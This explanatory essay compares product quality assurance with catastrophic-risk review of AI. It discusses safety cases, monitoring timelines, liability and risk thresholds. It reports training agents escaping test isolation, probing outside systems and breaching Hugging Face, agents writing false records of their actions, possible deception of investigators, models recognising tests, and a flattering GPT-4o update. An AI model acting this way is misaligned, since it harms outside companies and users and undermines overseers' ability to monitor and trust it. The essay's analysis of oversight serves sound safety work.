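Review before internal use matters because staff give models real work and access. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken a model offline after problems during internal use and built new safeguards for it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the pause but argues that monitoring a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions is not a lasting solution.

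### What a safety case for training would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI's guidelines and the July findings suggest what the developer would have to show:

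| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attack anyone | Alignment tests during training; checks that training doesn't reward cheating | The model recognises the tests |
| It can't get out if it tries | Attacks on the test environment by the developer's strongest models | The new model is more capable than the attackers |
| Staff will stop it in time | Replays of old incidents; timed drills | The next incident looks different |
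| The records are reliable | Logs that the model cannot alter | Gaps or false entries |

The last claim needs separate evidence because Wijk and colleagues found false records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These cases were small and obvious, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so evidence for the first claim has to come from earlier or smaller models. In August, OpenAI ran smaller-scale training and evaluations before it resumed its largest run. This evidence can also go out of date during training. In one of the runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on. Approval on the first day therefore needs to include limits that stop the run if the model's behaviour gets worse.

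The claim about stopping the model in time depends on how early the alert comes. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and allows staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after they first extracted data from its systems. An alert triggered by the break-in could have come too late, so the monitors have to detect the model leaving its test environment.

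OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what had happened in July. A better test came in September, when the isolation failed again and another agent in training reached the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

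OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It judges its own safety cases, as it does its capability thresholds, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate what causes such incidents and whether a developer's planned fixes would address them. The July investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, which were outside its agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the data, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

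### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The agency plans to demand information and testimony, including from METR, according to Mint. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took its first steps before the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, though the attack made the matter more urgent.

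The FTC enforces laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and has used them against companies that protected consumers' data poorly. It could perhaps treat a badly isolated test the same way, but the known victims were mostly businesses, and harm to consumers may be harder to show. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause, and rejects the idea that an agent is an independent actor. As of 1 October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

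### Companies that test agents or hire testers

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic do not establish an industry pattern, but it no longer considers the risk hypothetical. An agent can cause harm without expert hacking skills. Anthropic reports that Claude used only basic techniques, and an ordinary business agent may already have a working password.

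Suppose the retailer tests its refund assistant overnight on 1,000 cases, using its live payment account. If the assistant can refund up to £100 per case, it could pay out £100,000 before anyone arrives. Telling the assistant to use only test orders would not reliably prevent this. The retailer should give it an account that holds no real money, email addresses that the retailer controls, and passwords that work only in the test system. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the live systems from the test system and confirm that they can't.

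The retailer also needs to decide in advance what stops a test. It could end the run the first time the assistant tries to use an account or website outside the test, and name a person on each shift who can switch everything off. Some cases will be impossible to complete, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The assistant should get a pass on these for reporting that it cannot complete them, so that it has no reason to look for a workaround.

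If the retailer hires an outside tester, the contract should specify who isolates the test system, who checks the isolation and who watches the runs. Anthropic and Irregular both missed opportunities to catch the open connection, so the retailer should check the isolation itself, even if the tester is responsible for it. The retailer should also have access to the complete logs and require the tester to report any contact with an outside system at once, because the people affected may not have noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic initially made contact with had detected the intrusion.

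## What quality assurance and catastrophic-risk review each capture and omit

A retailer testing a refund assistant and a developer testing a model for hacking ability must both decide whether a system is safe enough. The table compares the main cases on six questions.

| Case | What is tested | Whose loss counts | Evidence | When exposure begins | Can the harm be reversed? | Who may say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
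| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Model | Users | Test scores and user ratings | At release | The update, yes; bad advice, often not | OpenAI |
| Singapore's tests | Application | The deployer and its customers | Mostly failure rates | At release | Usually, if someone notices | The deployer |
| Bank rules | Model in its intended use | The bank; in Singapore, customers too | Failure rates and real outcomes | At first use | Mostly, with money | The bank; examiners can act on unsafe practices |
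| Vendors' claims | Product | The buyer and the people it serves | Failure rates | At first use | A refund, yes; a missed sepsis case, often not | The buyer |
| Illinois audits | Developer's procedures | The public | Company records | Before the audit | Often not | Nobody; the auditor only reports |
| GPT-6 Astra | Model and safeguards | The public | Level of ability, and failure rates of safeguards | During development | Often not | OpenAI |
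| Test incidents, 2026 | Model in a test environment | Outside companies | Alerts and logs | During testing | Partly | The developer's staff |

Quality assurance and catastrophic-risk review differ on most of these questions but hardly at all on the last. Under both, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system nearly always decides whether to allow it.

A clean run of tests puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but failed attempts at a task put no comparable limit on its abilities. Breaking out of a hardened browser once shows that a model can do it, while a model that fails a hundred times might still succeed with a better prompt or another week of work.

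### The case for reviewing applications

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. A new ability has little effect until someone builds a product around it and other people change how they work. This takes time, during which people can find and correct faults.

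Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that most harm depends on context. Their earlier article *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of a phishing email, which may only tell an employee that a deadline is near and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so spam filters and lists of dangerous sites are better defences. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

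Safety engineers have long assessed systems in context. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers first define an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system should work properly. The retailer's domain might be order queries in English and refunds of up to £100. Its engineers can then list what could go wrong within those limits and what would happen outside them. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and Khlaaf considers its risks too numerous to assess. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its type, and no regulator has a standard safety test for vehicles in general.

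Frequent failures are also easier to fix. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1,000 refunds a month, the retailer can read a sample, correct the cause and see next month whether the number fell. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor known odds to work from. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

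An overall failure rate, however, depends on who uses the system as well as how the system behaves, and it doesn't identify what engineers need to repair. Khlaaf points out that engineers developed many reliability methods for hardware, where parts wear out at random. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. Language models add some randomness, but many of their faults are systematic too. Suppose a chatbot fails on 30% of questions in Chinese and almost none in English. Its overall failure rate is about 0.3% if one customer in 100 writes in Chinese, and 15% if half of them do.

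Another argument for this approach is that it makes someone clearly responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor give deployers and developers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, with regulation where market pressure is too weak. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to these results, though a handful of companies is thin evidence. They give social media as a counterexample. Researchers still dispute which social harms its feeds cause, so the companies that run them have been under less pressure to make them safer.

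Responsibility is clearest when a victim can connect a harm to a product, as when a customer knows who refused a refund. It is harder to assign when a criminal misuses a model, because the criminal, the developer and the company that hosts the model may all share the blame. In a 2024 article, Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility "extremely messy".

The 2026 test incidents weaken the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that a system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face never had to do this, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. But many of the mistakes that let it out were ordinary, such as poor isolation and an alert that did not stop the test. The incidents are a good reason to begin review before deployment, but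 they don't show that ordinary security controls would fail if staff applied them properly.

### The case for reviewing models before release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is mild for wrong refunds, because evidence arrives within weeks and the retailer can repay its customers, but it is much harder when the first conclusive evidence would be a catastrophe.

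Some releases are also irreversible. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, so only a review before publication can stop the release. Users can then remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Evaluation awareness makes this worse. Developers can respond by acting before a danger is certain. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A reviewer who required a measured failure rate would have had no grounds for those safeguards.

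The argument from slow adoption is weakest for deliberate attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For example, governments could help hospitals find flaws in their software, and companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

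Kapoor and Narayanan object to lasting restrictions on release because competitors can match leading models within months, so governments would need ever stricter controls to keep an ability scarce. They also object that restrictions fall on companies that make tools rather than on the people who misuse them. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access may help in the short run. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's hacking functions fits that reasoning. The disagreement is mostly about how long a restriction can work and who should impose it.

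Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more deeply with their critics about risks that might be zero. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research could show that the risk doesn't exist. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects defining a category of speculative risk and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example seems to support this objection. It would have been unwise to treat the 2% as zero before the better measurements came in, and an AI developer may have to decide on a release before anyone knows whether the risk is real.

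Catastrophic-risk review has its own serious weakness, which is that developers are too vague about the risks they promise to control. Critics with opposite views have noticed this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes that superintelligent AI built with current knowledge would most likely lead to disaster. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five developers' frameworks and finds that almost none address basic questions such as how much risk remains after all safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West distrust predictions of disaster, but they also object that developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or giving a number.

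Conventional safety engineering sets numerical limits on failure rates. On one common scale, the lowest "safety integrity level" allows a protective function to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Astra's own refusals failed in 8.5% of OpenAI's cyberattack tests, so by themselves they would reach only the lowest level, although OpenAI had other layers of protection. The comparison also makes the refusals look more reliable than they are, because attackers can keep trying until a request works.

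### What a firm's own accounts leave out

Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets, and its AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Even if a court orders the firm to pay the full trillion, the firm can lose only $10 billion.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $1 million |
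| Yearly benefit of halving the chance | $50 million | $0.5 million |

A safeguard that halves the chance and costs $5 million a year gains society ten times its cost but saves the firm only a tenth of it. Managers who carefully and honestly compared the firm's costs and benefits would therefore reject it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can know the chance is 1 in 10,000. The probability affects how much society should spend on the safeguard, but not the firm's share of the expected harm. That share is 1%, because $10 billion is 1% of $1 trillion.

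The example leaves out other motives. Managers may fear prison or disgrace, and presumably don't want to kill anyone. Some developers are also much larger than the one in the example. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion would cover the whole loss on paper, but it depends on future profits, which a catastrophe would probably destroy, so the money would not be there to compensate the victims.

Economists call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that such defendants have too little reason to take care, are too willing to take part in risky activities, and have less reason to buy insurance. One remedy is to require insurance. If the firm had to carry $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for this risk would be $10 million a year. The $5 million safeguard would pay for itself only if the insurer cut the premium by at least half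 in return, and the premium would still reflect only a tenth of the harm. The insurer would also have to estimate the probability and check the firm's precautions.

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. In return, it caps their liability. Victims can therefore count on more money than one operator could pay, but the operators still don't bear the full cost of the worst accident.

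As another remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If such near misses had a 1 in 10 chance each year in the example, damages of $1 billion for each would give the firm an expected cost of $100 million a year. This equals society's expected loss, and the firm could afford to pay. The court would have to judge how close the event came to disaster, which is difficult for the same reason that estimating probabilities is. Large damages might also discourage developers from looking for near misses, for example by searching their own old test records, which is how Anthropic found its models' intrusions.

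Regulation can require the safeguard directly, without waiting for harm, but this works only if the penalty is large enough. Illinois caps the penalty for a developer's repeated violation at $3 million, which is less than the safeguard costs in the example. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general argument, writing that companies compete by cutting safety when other people bear the cost, and that they stop once regulation makes them pay. But it is hard to make a company pay for harm that costs more than the company is worth.

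A firm's accounts can also leave out small losses to customers. Ten thousand wrongly refused refunds of £20 cost customers £200,000, but the firm's records may show a saving.

### What tests for extreme misuse miss

A review that looks mainly for catastrophes can miss harm spread thinly across many people, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. That version and the old one could get the same score on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon. According to OpenAI, the update flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than the one for the severe risks it tracked. It had also not made personal advice a primary focus, although many people had started to use ChatGPT for it.

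If bad advice had seriously injured one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users in a week, that would have been 5,000 people. But these injuries would not have met the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk, because each would have come from a separate conversation and the definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 deliberately covers a narrower range of risks than the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues limited it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, so that it would complement other assessments, including that of a United Nations panel. The report still covers some risks short of catastrophe, such as everyday unreliability and the effects of AI companions on lonely people. But a bank that used it as a checklist could fail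 to notice that a lending model treats one group unfairly.

Reviewers who examine one model at a time can miss large harms too. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* warns that catastrophes may come from several models together or through a long chain of indirect causes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they had learned, so testing one agent alone could have understated what the group could do.

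Quality assurance and catastrophic-risk review can both miss harms that arise when many organisations use the same model. Suppose that 1,000 employers use one model to screen job applicants, and that each employer's results pass a fairness test. An applicant whom the model misjudges may be rejected by all 1,000. No employer's review would find this, because each employer sees only its own applicants, and a test of the model's hacking ability doesn't examine hiring decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider systemic harms such as entrenched discrimination and concentrated power far more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. Ordinary quality assurance doesn't measure those harms either, so their argument supports review beyond a company's own product tests.

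### Attempts to combine the two

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, proposes putting some safety measures in the model and others in the application or its surroundings. Developers could handle harms that are similar in every setting or that nobody can undo, and deployers could handle the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor already make exceptions for some content, so the two sides differ mainly on how much belongs in each group. The division fails when a harm depends on both. GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra whose release OpenAI cancelled, is an example. Its tendency to exceed its instructions was a quality fault that became dangerous because of what the model could probably do.

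*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) attempts to cover all aspects of safety in one safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument applies to both narrow systems and those built on frontier models. It keeps established principles, such as attending to context and matching effort to risk, and adds the new hazards that come from advanced abilities. It also covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the technology.

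The retailer could use this structure for an assistant built on Astra. It would have to show that the assistant follows the refund policy, and that the model won't misuse the payment account if a task is impossible. The retailer can test the first claim itself. Evidence for the second comes largely from OpenAI, which doesn't know how the retailer has set up the account. The retailer also can't work out from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks how often the assistant would misuse a payment tool. A combined safety case would show this gap, but someone would still have to test how the model behaves with this particular account.

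Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a way to connect the numbers. A risk threshold specifies how much harm is acceptable, and they consider it more principled than a capability threshold. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. When the result is small, the added chance is roughly:

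number of groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × chance that each then succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 groups try each year, 2% get past the safeguards, and the developer accepts an average of at most 0.001 successes a year. One group a year gets past on average, so the model must give that group no more than a 0.1% chance of success. If only 0.2% get past, the developer can release a model that gives each of those groups a 1% chance. Applying the formula therefore requires evidence from both quality assurance, which can measure how often the safeguards fail, and threshold reviews, which examine the model's ability, on which a group's chance of success depends.

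It also needs the first number, how many groups will try, which neither kind of review supplies. If 500 groups try instead of 50, the risk is ten times higher and the same model fails. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, so developers would often have to guess. A developer that wanted to release its model could guess low, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove the guess.

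Other industries already combine the two concerns. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for shared features in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the methods used for critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to AI developers' safety frameworks. Medicines are perhaps the closest model, because a regulator can refuse a drug before sale and doctors report side effects afterwards. But the regulator approves a drug for stated uses and its ingredients stay the same, whereas customers find new uses for a language model and developers replace it every few months.

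Nuclear engineers also distinguish individual risk, which is one person's yearly chance of death, from societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. Khlaaf and Myers West trace both measures to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis. In a town of a million, 100 separate deaths a year give each resident a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. An accident that kills 10,000 people once a century, on average, gives each resident the same risk. A limit on individual risk alone would treat these two cases alike, though most people would probably fear the accident more. The 100 separate deaths a year would not count towards a limit on large accidents. An AI developer could set both limits, and would then have to test for common harms as well as rare disasters.

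Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure risks and the public, through its institutions, should decide which to accept. AI developers now both measure the risks and decide which to accept. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A combined framework would improve the evidence for that decision, but the developer would still make it unless a law gave someone else the power to refuse.

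Some measures have support from both sides. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. They list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as areas of agreement, though in May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States. In their 2025 essay they also supported a duty to report incidents. These reports would help fill in the missing number in the risk formula by showing how often people try to misuse these systems and how often they succeed.
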